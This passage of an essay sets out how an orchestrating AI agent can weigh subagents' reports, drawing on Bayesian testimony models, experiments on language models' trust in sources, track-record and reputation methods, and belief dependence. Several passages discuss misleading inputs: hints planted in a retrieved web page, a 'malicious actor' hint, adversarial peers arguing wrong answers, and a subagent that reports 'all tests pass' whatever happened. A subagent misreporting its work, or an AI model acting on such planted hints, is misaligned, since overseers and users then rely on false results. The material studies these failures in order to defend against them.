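| True | Unreliable | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| False | Reliable | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| False | Unreliable | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 |

The products add up to 0.30. The two rows where the claim is true make up 0.075 of that, so the orchestrator's belief in the claim should rise from 10% to 25%. Only 0.05 of the total comes from a reliable sender, so trust in the subagent should fall from 50% to about 17%.

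In the model, trust in a sender rises only when its claim is more probable than *a*, the chance that an unreliable sender would have made the claim whether or not it was true. A careless subagent that writes "all tests pass" nearly every time has an *a* close to 1, so its report does not raise the orchestrator's trust in it, even when the orchestrator already expected the tests to pass.

*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments in which participants read claims, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and learned that the speaker was a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Participants gave more weight to claims from reliable speakers, and they also changed their opinion of the speaker depending on how expected the claim was.

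One objection is that a receiver who reasons like this is judging the sender by the receiver's own opinions. If the one-line repair really did remove the only bug, the orchestrator now trusts the subagent less even though it was right. When the subagent makes another true claim that the orchestrator gives a 10% chance, the orchestrator's belief will rise only to about 13%, not 25%, so an orchestrator that starts out wrong can become harder to correct with each attempt.

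In Olsson's model, a report can even count as evidence against what it claims. The receiver spreads its belief over every possible reliability, from always right to always wrong, and a report multiplies the odds on the claim by *M* / (1 − *M*), where *M* is the average of that spread. A report therefore lowers the odds when *M* is below 0.5. That may be sensible with a used-car dealer, but Collins and colleagues note that simulated societies built on Olsson's model typically split into opposed camps, as each side comes to treat the other's claims as evidence to the contrary. Merdes and colleagues find it troubling that a receiver's starting opinions can decide whether a report counts for or against a claim. They argue that neither model solves the basic problem of how trust in testimony can get started.

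If a receiver updates its trust after each report on the same question and then forgets the report, its final belief depends on the order of the reports, which is hard to defend as rational. The receiver can avoid this by keeping every report and recalculating from its original priors. Merdes and colleagues think this is unrealistic for people, but it is easier for an orchestrator, as long as the earlier reports are still in its context.

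None of these repairs helps an orchestrator whose priors are badly wrong. It needs evidence that doesn't depend on its own opinions, such as a record of which past claims turned out to be correct or a test it runs itself. Even then there are limits. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) used simulations of otherwise ideal reasoners to identify conditions in which no strategy for estimating the quality of evidence helps. In the checkout case, a careful orchestrator should probably lower its trust a little after a surprising report and spend its effort on checking the claim.

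### Professors, friends and dogs

Guo and colleagues tested how three small open models (Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B) respond to a bare claim. For each model they chose 800 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of academic knowledge, and picked one option in each, right or wrong. They ran each question up to 500 times without a hint to see how often the model chose that option. Then they repeated the runs with an added sentence such as "A professor thinks the answer is (C)", sometimes replacing the professor with "my friend" or "my dog". The models wrote out their reasoning, which sometimes discussed the dog's intuition, before answering.

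The pattern of the models' updates was close to what Bayes' rule requires. Each source shifted the log-odds by roughly the same amount on average, whether the model had given the option a 10% or a 90% chance, and the probabilities of the other options mostly stayed in proportion to one another. The sizes of the shifts were harder to justify. The professor's word raised the log-odds by 3.86 in Qwen and 3.42 in Gemma, while the dog's raised them by 2.40 and 2.08, about as much as the friend's. By the four-option formula, a shift of 2.40 would suit a predictor that is right 79% of the time.

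The models weren't told how accurate the dog was, but in another experiment Guo and colleagues did give the source's accuracy. The prompt described an independent predictor that was correct with a stated probability and otherwise chose at random among the three wrong options, which is exactly the situation the formula covers.

| Stated accuracy | Shift required by Bayes' rule | Average shift in Gemma | Average shift in Qwen |
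|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | minus infinity | +1.72 | +2.00 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +1.52 | +2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | +1.59 | +2.70 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +1.61 | +2.89 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +1.68 | +3.30 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +1.91 | +3.99 |

Models can give a report too little weight as well as too much. If a predictor is never right, the option it names must be wrong, yet when such a predictor named an option, Qwen became more likely to choose it, going from 49% to 79%. Gemma hardly responded to the predictor's stated accuracy, so it also gave too little weight to a predictor that was right 95% of the time.

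The models could move away from an option when a hint explicitly rejected it. Saying that a professor thought the answer was *not* C lowered the log-odds of C by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But the models seem to have failed to treat a source's low accuracy as a reason to doubt its hint. Even a hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" slightly raised the log-odds of the suggested option, by about 0.44 in both models.

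The models may have followed the hints partly to agree with the user who passed them on, but they also followed hints that Guo and colleagues placed in a passage described in the prompt as retrieved from an external web page, much like a tool return. Warning the models that the excerpt was untrusted and that they should not rely on its answer reduced the shift by 1 to 2 units, but the shift stayed clearly above zero.

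Training may explain some of this. Guo and colleagues trained a tiny model on an artificial task with one informative source and one useless one, and then rewarded it equally for following either. It ended up following the useless source too, though less strongly. They could not check whether this had happened to the language models. Sampling so many answers from large models was also too expensive, so these figures may not hold for the models that usually run as orchestrators.

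### Judging a source and using the judgment

A receiver that gives too much weight to a bad source may have misjudged the source, or judged it correctly but failed to act on that judgment. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, distinguished between these failures in 13 models, including several large commercial ones. They asked each model a question with a numerical answer, such as a country's ratio of teachers to pupils in a given year. Then they told it that a named news outlet gave a particular figure, and asked again. The figure was either the true answer or a third, half, two times or three times the true answer. The 132 outlets varied in popularity and, separately, in reliability, as measured by a score that combines several existing ratings.

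A sensible receiver would change its answer more for a reliable outlet than for an unreliable one, but the models showed almost no tendency to do so. The overall correlation between the size of the change and the outlet's reliability was 0.03, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that larger changes always go with more reliable outlets. The correlation with popularity was 0.07. When Ashkinaze and colleagues compared two outlets giving equally distorted figures for the same question, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable outlet 51% or 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. Larger and newer models were better at recognising figures that would bring them closer to the truth, but no better at distinguishing the outlets. The newest model tested was GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced several times.

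To find the cause, Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each outlet's reliability before answering again. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the real scores, so they were partly accurate but wrong about many outlets. The changes in the models' answers had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings. The models were only partly using those ratings, so even perfect ones would not have been enough.

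Asking for the rating raised the correlation between updates and real reliability to 0.089, which is still low. Prompting the models to combine their earlier answer and the new evidence in a Bayesian way also made them more sensitive to reliability, but it made them change their answers too much and abandon more correct ones.

A model's stated confidence can make it look better at weighing evidence than it is. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o evidence supporting correct answers and attributed it either to an authoritative source or to something like an anonymous online post. Both models expressed more confidence when the source was authoritative, but their accuracy did not always improve. An orchestrator might similarly describe a subagent's report as weak evidence and then act on it as if it were strong.

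If an orchestrator wrongly estimates a subagent's reliability, the developer can supply measured error rates. If the orchestrator has those rates but doesn't use them, it would be safer for ordinary code to calculate the posterior odds and pass on the result.

### A reporter of unstated reliability

Newer commercial models are good at the calculation itself. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models in a game with two urns, one containing mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The model knows the proportions and the prior probability of each urn, and it sees one chip from the chosen urn. Another participant then draws a chip from the same urn and reports its colour. The participant tells the truth 80% of the time, but the model isn't told this and must estimate the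 participant's reliability before judging which urn is in use.

Here the report is about a piece of evidence, and not directly about the question the model has to answer. If *p* is the share of red chips in the red urn and *q* the chance that the report is truthful, a report of red should shift the log-odds of the red urn by

log[((1 − *p*) + *q*(2*p* − 1)) / (*p* − *q*(2*p* − 1))].

With *p* = 0.7, a red chip the model sees for itself is worth 0.85. A report of red from a participant who is truthful 80% of the time is worth only 0.49, and one from a participant who is truthful half the time is worth nothing. The subagent's test report has the same structure. Passing tests are only evidence that the checkout works, so even a perfectly honest report can't be worth more than the tests.

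In nine of the ten configurations, the models combined the evidence correctly to within rounding. Nearly all the variation came from the reliability they chose, and many chose exactly 0.5, which means the report provides no evidence either way. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 73% of sessions. The larger OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, chose 0.5 in more than a third of sessions and complete trust in most of the rest. Claude Opus 5 never chose 0.5 and usually gave a figure around 0.9. Hardly any answers fell between 0.5 and 0.6, so Arnold and colleagues conclude that a model choosing 0.5 is declining to judge the participant rather than expressing strong doubt.

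The models' explanations recall the dispute between reductionists and anti-reductionists. OpenAI's smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote that it had no independent information about a participant's honesty, and chose 0.5. Opus wrote that it had no track record either but no reason to discount the participant's word, and chose 0.9. The true figure was 0.8, so Opus's default was more accurate here, but Luna's would have been more accurate for a participant who lied half the time. An orchestrator's default may therefore depend on which model the developer picked.

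How far a report moves an agent's belief may also depend on irrelevant details about the sender. Arnold and colleagues mainly studied how models treat people from different groups, and they varied only the participant's description. At high reasoning effort, Luna declined to judge 46% of participants described as Black and 9% of those described as white. Among the participants it did judge, it gave the Black participants slightly more trust, so an audit of only those cases would have missed the difference in how often it declined.

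When Arnold and colleagues warned Luna at low effort that the participant's reports were not always accurate, its trust in the participants it judged fell only from 0.83 to 0.77. But it declined to judge about twice as many participants described as Black as before, and nearly three times as many described as white. The warning mostly made the model discard reports, when it should have given them a little less weight. Scoring the model's estimates and showing it after each of twelve rounds whether the report had been true worked much better. Luna's trust at low effort then rose from about 0.51 to 0.76, close to the correct figure. When its estimates were scored without revealing the truth, it chose 0.5 almost every time.

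### How firmly a model holds what it was told

A model may reach the right probability after a report and still respond wrongly to later evidence. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen twenty in forty can both put the chance of heads at 50%. If both started with no idea of the coin's bias, one more head should move the first person's estimate to 60% and the second's to only about 51%. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, use "content" for a belief's current prediction and "weight" for the number of new observations the belief is worth.

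Li and colleagues gave nine open models either a full record of 64 coin tosses or a one-line summary of the counts. Both contain the same evidence about the coin, so each should be worth 64 observations. They then added new tosses and measured how far the models' estimates moved. Depending on the model and the wording of the question, the models treated the full record as worth between 20 and 53 observations, and the summary as worth between 9 and 151. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest, with 8 billion.

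A subagent's report is usually a summary. If it states that the checkout worked in 60 of 64 trial runs, the orchestrator may abandon that belief after a few new failures, or keep relying on it much longer than it should. Writing out the arithmetic seems to fix this. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts and added the new ones. They then gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether they saw a summary or the record. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms about the right weight, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight of the record.

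Li and colleagues also tested testimony directly by telling the models that a source with a stated record of accuracy had reported the coin's chance of heads. Suppose a source that is right 95% of the time reports a 75% chance, and its figure carries no information when it is wrong. A Bayesian receiver would first estimate the chance of heads at about 74%. If only four of the next sixteen tosses came up heads, the probability that the source was right would fall from 95% to about 1%, and the receiver would rely almost entirely on the tosses.

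Of the six models that Li and colleagues tested in this way, only Qwen3-32B both discounted the source at the start and dropped the source's claim once the tosses contradicted it. Llama-3.1-8B kept the reported figure regardless of the new tosses when asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred, but revised it when asked the equivalent question of how likely heads was on the next toss.

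## Learning from track records which agents to believe

Most of the calculations so far assumed a known accuracy. An orchestrator usually has to estimate one, most obviously when two subagents disagree. Suppose one reports that the checkout crash comes from the discount code, and the other says it comes from the payment library. The orchestrator can't believe both, so a default right to believe senders doesn't help it choose.

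In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) discusses the human version of this problem, in which a novice has to decide which of two people claiming to be experts to believe. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, signs of interest or bias, and the experts' past records.

Goldman's novice has no opinions on the subject, or too little confidence in them to use them. An orchestrator is in a somewhat better position because it can read the code and form a view. Scientists judge one another partly by comparing a colleague's claims with their own, which Philip Kitcher calls direct calibration. But an orchestrator that runs on the same model as its subagents may share their mistakes.

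### What a novice can go on

Experts' arguments give a novice limited help in deciding whom to believe, because they rest largely on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth the novice can't check. The novice can still notice when one expert rebuts every point and the other never replies, and Goldman accepts this as an inconclusive sign of greater expertise. He is more wary of quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. He cites Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it. The warning applies strongly to language models, because the people who rate answers during training tend to prefer clear and confident ones.

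Agreement from other experts counts only to the extent that they don't just repeat one another. Appraisals of an expert include degrees and professional licences. The nearest equivalents for a model are its benchmark scores and its developer's name, which are weak evidence of how accurately a subagent reports its own test runs.

Evidence of bias is often easier to get. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Similarly, a subagent supplied by the payment company and instructed to defend its products would be a poor judge of whether the payment library is at fault.

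Goldman thinks past records may be the best source of evidence about which expert to believe. A novice who can't tell which expert is right today apparently couldn't tell who was right last year either, but Goldman answers that a claim only experts can judge at one time can be checked by anyone later. Few people in 2001 could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about air conditioning can tell when a repair has worked.

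A subagent's diagnosis becomes checkable in the same way. Only an agent that understands the code can judge beforehand whether line 212 causes the crash, but once the line is repaired, anyone can enter an expired discount code and see whether the crash recurs. Goldman adds that such successes are hard to attribute to luck when there were many possible answers. Picking the faulty line out of thousands is therefore better evidence of skill than correctly reporting that the tests pass, which a subagent could do by guessing.

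### Counting right and wrong claims

The simplest way to keep a record is to count. Assume that each of a subagent's claims of one kind is true with the same unknown probability *p*, and that one result doesn't affect the next. An orchestrator that knows nothing about the subagent can begin with a uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If *r* claims then turn out right and *s* turn out wrong, Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by *p<sup>r</sup>*(1 − *p*)*<sup>s</sup>*. The result is a beta distribution with parameters *r* + 1 and *s* + 1, and its mean is

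(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

If 18 of 20 claims were right, the estimate is 19/22, or about 0.86. This is slightly below the raw 90% because the uniform prior has the same effect as having already seen one right claim and one wrong one. About 95% of the distribution lies between 0.70 and 0.97, so the agent's reliability is still quite uncertain after 20 results.

If the developer moves the subagent to a new version of its model, the old results are still some evidence of its reliability, much as Goldman infers that people trained by proven experts probably have similar expertise. One simple policy is to halve the old counts, to 9 right and 1 wrong. The estimate is then 10/12, or about 0.83, with a wider range of 0.59 to 0.98. The estimate barely changes, but new results now move it further. If the new version gets its first three claims wrong, the estimate falls to 0.67, whereas with the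 full record it would have fallen only to 0.76.

A single count of correct reports can make a useless sender look reliable. If 18 of 20 jobs passed their tests, a subagent that always writes "all tests pass" is right 18 times out of 20, even though it is just as likely to write this when the tests fail. To estimate the likelihood ratio, the orchestrator should keep separate counts for jobs that passed and jobs that failed. This subagent reported a pass on all 18 jobs that passed, for an estimate of 19/20, and on both that failed, for an estimate of 3/4. The ratio is about 1.3, so its report is very weak evidence that the tests passed. Two failed jobs are too few for a good estimate, which is another reason to test subagents on deliberately broken code.

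### Reputation systems

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) applied this formula to online trade, where strangers had to decide whether to deal with each other. After each sale the parties rate one another, and a central service adds up the ratings, giving more weight to those from people with better reputations. Under the paper's weighting formula, one positive rating counts as half a rating if it comes from someone with three positive ratings and no negative ones, and as nothing if it comes from someone with no ratings.

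They also included a forgetting factor, *λ*, which multiplies the old counts each time a new result arrives. In one of their examples, a trader gets 25 good ratings and then 25 bad ones. If the system forgets nothing, the estimate is still 0.5 after the last bad rating. With *λ* = 0.9, it falls below 0.5 after seven bad ratings. But at that setting the system never has more than about ten results' worth of evidence, so even a perfect sender can't score above 11/12. ElSalamouny (2009) lists several other systems built on the beta model and points out its main assumption, that each partner's chance of success stays fixed over time. A forgetting factor roughly corrects for changes in that chance.

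Developers have since adapted these systems to language models. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), each agent rates a peer's work separately from what the peer says about other agents, which is sensible because a good programmer may be a poor judge of programmers. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), negotiating agents only count what their counterparts did, and ordinary code calculates the trust scores. This avoids relying on a model to weigh the evidence, which many models do badly.

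*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a more cautious figure for high-stakes decisions, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. This is about 0.70 for an agent that was right 18 times out of 20 but only 0.44 for one that was right three times out of three, so a short lucky run can't make an agent look dependable.

Early luck can do lasting harm when agents also learn from one another. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of scientists who were all estimating the bias of the same coin. In each round, every scientist tossed the coin once and imperfectly combined the result with the opinions of those who had predicted past tosses best. Everyone could see everyone else's complete, correctly scored record, yet the community ended up less accurate than one whose members ignored each other's opinions. Being among the most trusted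 members was also a worse sign of being right.

This happened because a few scientists did well by chance at the start, and the others moved towards their views. Once everyone held similar opinions, their records became similar too, and nobody could tell from them who was good. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited 50 tosses before using the records, and slightly when half of them picked their informants at random. Huang also discusses a more optimistic model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman, in which agents learn more slowly whom to consult. Neither involves language models, but both suggest that an orchestrator should not rely on a short record. It should also score the answers that subagents gave before they read each other's.

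### Estimating reliability without an answer key

When nobody finds out which answers were right, a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 can still estimate each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes alone. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) explains that the method estimates the frequency of each true answer and a confusion matrix for each judge. The matrix is a table of how often the judge gives each verdict for each true answer. For yes-or-no claims, it contains the two rates needed to calculate the likelihood ratio.

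The usual procedure takes the majority vote on each item as a provisional answer key. It scores each judge against that key, recalculates the probable answers with more weight on the better judges, and repeats until the scores and answers stop changing much.

A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose three reviewing agents vote on many repairs, and each is equally accurate on good and bad ones. Let *c*<sub>12</sub> be twice the rate at which reviewers 1 and 2 agree, minus one, and define *c*<sub>13</sub> and *c*<sub>23</sub> in the same way. If the reviewers make their mistakes independently, then *c*<sub>12</sub> = (2*p*<sub>1</sub> − 1)(2*p*<sub>2</sub> − 1), where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are their accuracies. The other pairs work the same way, so

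(2*p*<sub>1</sub> − 1)² = *c*<sub>12</sub> × *c*<sub>13</sub> / *c*<sub>23</sub>.

If the pairs agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time, the values of *c* are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The right-hand side is then 0.64, so reviewer 1 must be right 90% of the time. The other two are right 80% and 70% of the time. The equation would also hold if the three reviewers were wrong 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, so we have to assume that the majority is usually right.

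This method depends on the reviewers being independent given the true answer. Suppose reviewers 2 and 3 are copies of one model that make identical mistakes and are right 70% of the time, while reviewer 1 is still right 90% of the time. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with reviewer 1 in 66% of cases. The same formula then estimates the copies' accuracy at 100% and reviewer 1's at 66%, so it ranks the most accurate reviewer last.

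*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) warns that models used as judges may well break the independence assumption, because they share training data and model families. Other methods that work from votes alone have the same weakness. The method in *AGORA* (2026) matches the accuracy of Dawid and Skene's with several times fewer items, but it inherits any bias that all the judges share. In the example with the copies, checking even a few dozen repairs by hand would probably reveal the problem.

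### Whether language models use the record

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use a peer's history in *Epistemic Context Learning*. In their first experiments, a model answered mathematics or coding questions after seeing two peers' answers, along with five earlier rounds in which one peer had always been right and the other always wrong. Zhou and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, by rewarding correct final answers. In one version the peers gave only their answers to the current question, and in another they also gave their reasoning.

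The models improved, but this didn't show that they had learned whom to trust, since they might simply have picked the more convincing answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore swapped the peers' roles for the final question, so that the peer with the perfect record was wrong and the other was right. A model that relied on the record should have done very badly. In a further test, both peers were wrong. These are the results for the trained Qwen model on mathematics:

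| Final question | Peers give answers only | Peers also give reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Same peer right as before | 73.0% | 86.5% |
| Roles swapped | 62.2% | 81.1% |
| Both peers wrong | 5.4% | 48.7% |

Swapping the roles made little difference, so the model was mostly ignoring the history. When both peers were wrong, it usually failed too, although a version trained without peers scored 64.9% on the same kind of question. The model trained with peers had learned to choose between their two answers without properly checking either.

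As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues propose having the model judge its peers before it sees their current answers. In the first stage, the model reads only the history and writes a short assessment of each peer. In the second, it gets the new question, the peers' answers, and this assessment in place of the history. Because the model has already written the assessment, a persuasive new answer can't influence it.

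This helped even without training. On coding questions, when the models saw only their peers' answers, Qwen rose from 50.0% to 75.7% and Llama from 37.8% to 63.5%. Zhou and colleagues then trained Qwen with an extra reward for naming the reliable peer in the first stage. It reached 81.1% on mathematics and 89.2% on coding when it saw only answers, and 100% on both when it saw the peers' reasoning. When the model saw everything at once, the same reward lowered its mathematics score from 73.0% to 62.2%, apparently because it had learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers.

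A model can reach 100% simply by identifying the reliable peer and copying its answers. The larger experiments were harder, with four peers and two difficult question sets, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. In the adversarial version, all four peers were the same model, with one defending the right answer and the others arguing for wrong ones. On a question about sound entering a denser medium, for example, one peer insisted that the direction never changes and called this "the absolute, undeniable truth of acoustics".

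The next table gives results for MMLU-Pro with answers only. As before, the last column shows results when the trusted peer gives a wrong answer to the final question. Only the two Qwen models had extra training.

| Model | No history | Two-stage method | Two-stage method, trusted peer now wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 70.0% | 82.2% | 63.3% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 71.1% | 83.3% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 87.8% | 77.8% |
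| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 97.8% | 66.7% |

All five models did better with the history as long as the reliable peer stayed reliable. The test had only 90 questions, so GPT-5-mini's gain amounts to three more correct answers. In a more natural version, where the peers were four different models trying to answer correctly, the strongest models improved little and sometimes did worse. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 87.8% to 85.6%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the best peer, Gemini 3 Flash, had no knowledge that Gemini 3 Pro lacked.

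When the trusted peer became unreliable, every model in the table did worse than it would have without any history. Zhou and colleagues take the drop as proof that the models now use the record, which is fair, but this reliance is also the method's main danger. On these figures, Gemini 3 Flash would do worse with the history than without it if the trusted peer became unreliable in more than about 43% of cases. On the harder GPQA questions, the same calculation puts the threshold at only 16%. GPT-5-mini was less affected, perhaps because it checked the answers more carefully itself.

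In the adversarial version of the experiment, one peer was always right and the others were always wrong, which made the record unusually informative. Five rounds would be much less informative with more realistic peers. A peer that is right 70% of the time would match or beat one that is right 90% of the time in about a third of such histories. But the record was also unusually hard to read, because it had no answer key and the model had to work out for itself who had been right. The larger models still named the reliable peer at least 85% of the time. On GPQA, the two small Qwen models did so only 40% to 53% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Judging a record without knowing the right answers is Goldman's difficulty again, and an orchestrator can avoid it by storing the outcome of each job along with the claim.

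Choosing better sources doesn't guarantee better answers either. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) gave six agents one passage each for questions that needed two particular passages. The same two agents always held the useful passages, but the others weren't told this. Agents that kept their records from 40 earlier questions consulted other holders of useful passages more often, by 4.9 percentage points with one model and 4.1 with another. The accuracy of the final answers changed by −1.3 and +0.2 points, both within the margin of error. An agent still has to recognise a good answer when it gets one, and a modest change in whom it asks may be too small to affect accuracy.

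### When the record stops applying

A track record is evidence about particular kinds of task. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) told six models about two villagers who forecast the river level every week. One had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. All six models gave the better forecaster's new river forecasts 16 to 41 points more credence on a 100-point scale. Five of them also gave that villager's claims about other natural causes, such as whether goat pens had caused a summer fever, 18 to 30 points more credence. Those five gave almost no extra credence to the villager's claims about spirits.

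The models do limit which claims they apply a track record to, but it isn't clear that they set the limit in the right place. DeepSeek-V3 gave the better forecaster as much extra credence about fevers and other hidden causes as about the river, although skill at reading water levels is weak evidence of medical knowledge. An orchestrator could make the same mistake if it trusted a subagent's diagnosis of a crash because the subagent had always reported its test runs correctly.

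The conflict-resolution system described above is the strictest, starting every agent at 0.5 in each new domain. This prevents misplaced trust but discards relevant evidence and leaves few results in each category. *Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) uses a gradual version. It represents each question as a list of numbers, scores a peer's past answers +1 if right and −1 if wrong, and multiplies each score by the square of the old question's similarity to the new one. Older results count for less. In one test where the reliable peer changed, the method raised a very small model's accuracy in choosing peers from 46% to 71%.

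Fading old counts helps only after errors have begun to show, and a model can change without announcement. Guan notes that model names in commercial interfaces don't guarantee fixed weights, and excluded an early set of results because a routing service had sent requests for one Qwen model to different providers, where it behaved differently. A developer who controls the subagents can keep the model version fixed and reduce the old counts at each update. The orchestrator can check an outside agent by occasionally repeating a few old jobs with known answers and looking for changes.

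Feedback is often missing. Feng and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily with the share of past answers whose correctness the system learned. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) says early reputation systems for online services never got beyond prototypes because too few people rated anything. It expects agents to do better because they interact constantly and can write down their reasons as they go.

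Missing feedback is also rarely random. Suppose a subagent reports that 100 jobs passed, but 20 of them failed and customers complain about only five of those. An orchestrator that counts silence as success will record 95 correct reports instead of 80. It should count only jobs that somebody has checked, including some picked at random.

Finally, a sender can build a good record on easy claims. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned through honest sales and by praising each other. Jøsang and Ismail propose giving more weight to ratings from expensive transactions, so that a hundred trivial successes aren't enough to make one large claim credible. The same problem can arise without dishonesty, since an orchestrator that mostly gives a subagent small repairs will see mostly successes.

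Huang mentions that a top scientist who takes on only very difficult questions may have a worse record than a mediocre one. Similarly, an orchestrator that sends its hardest bugs to its best subagent may eventually stop doing so if it relies on raw counts. Giving every subagent some of the same jobs would allow a fair comparison.

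## When agreement between agents is extra evidence

An orchestrator with good records on all its subagents still has to decide how much evidence their agreement adds when several of them report the same thing. Zach Barnett's *Belief Dependence* (2019) introduces the problem with a student who cheats in a logic exam. (Zach Barnett is not the David James Barnett who wrote about memory and testimony.) The student peeks at the answers of Anna, Beth and Chad, who are equally good at logic. Anna has marked a statement false, and Beth and Chad have marked it true. The student should apparently go with Beth and Chad, since they outnumber Anna. But if the student saw Chad copy Beth's answer, there is only one independent answer on each side.

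The general principle is that if one opinion depends wholly on another, it adds no support to the claim they share. Adam Elga calls a version of this principle "completely uncontroversial", and Thomas Kelly accepts it too, although they disagree about how much people should change their minds when an equally capable person disagrees with them. The principle matters to an orchestrator whenever two of three reviewers approve the checkout repair. Deciding when one opinion depends wholly on another is harder, and some philosophers think the principle is false.

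### The guru and his followers

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If the guru is right 90% of the time, so is every follower. A novice who gave some weight to every reliable believer would therefore become more confident as the guru gained followers, which is absurd.

Let *H* be a claim, *X* the guru's belief in it and *Y* a follower's belief in it. The likelihood ratio for both beliefs together is

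P(*X* and *Y* | *H*) / P(*X* and *Y* | not *H*) = [P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*)].

The first bracket is the evidence from the guru's belief alone, and the second is the evidence the follower's belief adds. A slavish follower is certain to agree with the guru whether or not the guru is right, so the second bracket is 1/1 and the follower adds no evidence.

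Even a follower who sometimes disagrees with the guru may add no evidence. If he agrees 80% of the time when the guru is right and 80% of the time when the guru is wrong, his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A follower's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong.

Suppose a subagent's reported pass raises the orchestrator's confidence from 70% to 85%. If a reviewer endorses 80% of the subagent's reports whether or not they are true, its endorsement leaves that confidence at 85%. If the reviewer endorses 95% of the true reports and 30% of the false ones, the second bracket is 95/30, or about 3.2, and its endorsement raises confidence to 95%.

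Goldman describes two ways a second person's agreement can add evidence. The second person can reach the belief by a separate route, as when two eyewitnesses see the same event. Or they can listen to the first person's reasons, look for objections, and agree only after answering them. A small group whose members do either may deserve more trust than a much larger group whose members don't. Goldman's example is that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them.

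### Followers who choose their source well

David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argues that the principle does not always hold. (C. A. J. Coady, who argued from the Martian language, is a different philosopher.) Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the objection with a weather forecaster in Porto Alegre who predicts a cold day. Sensible people who know the forecaster's record believe the prediction without checking weather data. They may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters. If so, their trust is evidence that this forecaster is worth believing. Andrew Alexandra (2014), reviewing David Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive and applies it to climate scientists who rely on a few colleagues' work but are well placed to judge whose work is sound.

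Coady is right about the forecaster, but Goldman's formula can accommodate the case. Suppose a newcomer thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be good, and right 90% of the time, or useless, and right half the time. If the newcomer had no view about the weather, a forecast of a cold day should make them 70% confident that the day will be cold. A local resident then accepts the forecast. The newcomer knows that this resident relies on good forecasters 80% of the time and on useless ones 20% of the time. The chance that the forecaster is good rises to 80%, and the chance of a cold day to 82%. Good forecasters are right more often, so the resident is more likely to agree when the forecast is true, and the second bracket in Goldman's formula is therefore above 1.

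However many such followers accept the forecast, the newcomer's confidence can't pass 90%, because their acceptance is evidence only about the forecaster. Similarly, if ten agents all rely on the same page about the payment library, that may be a good sign that the page is reliable, but none of them has checked whether this particular sentence on it is correct.

Coady makes a similar case for rumours. People tend not to repeat what they find implausible, so he thinks a rumour usually deserves more belief the further it spreads. Alexandra replies that people who share false beliefs will find the same false rumours plausible. Workplace rumours have often proved accurate, but workers have a stake in the truth, some can check the rumour, and everyone knows who is unreliable. Models that learned from the same text are more like the people Alexandra describes, so if one accepts a false claim, the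 others probably will too.

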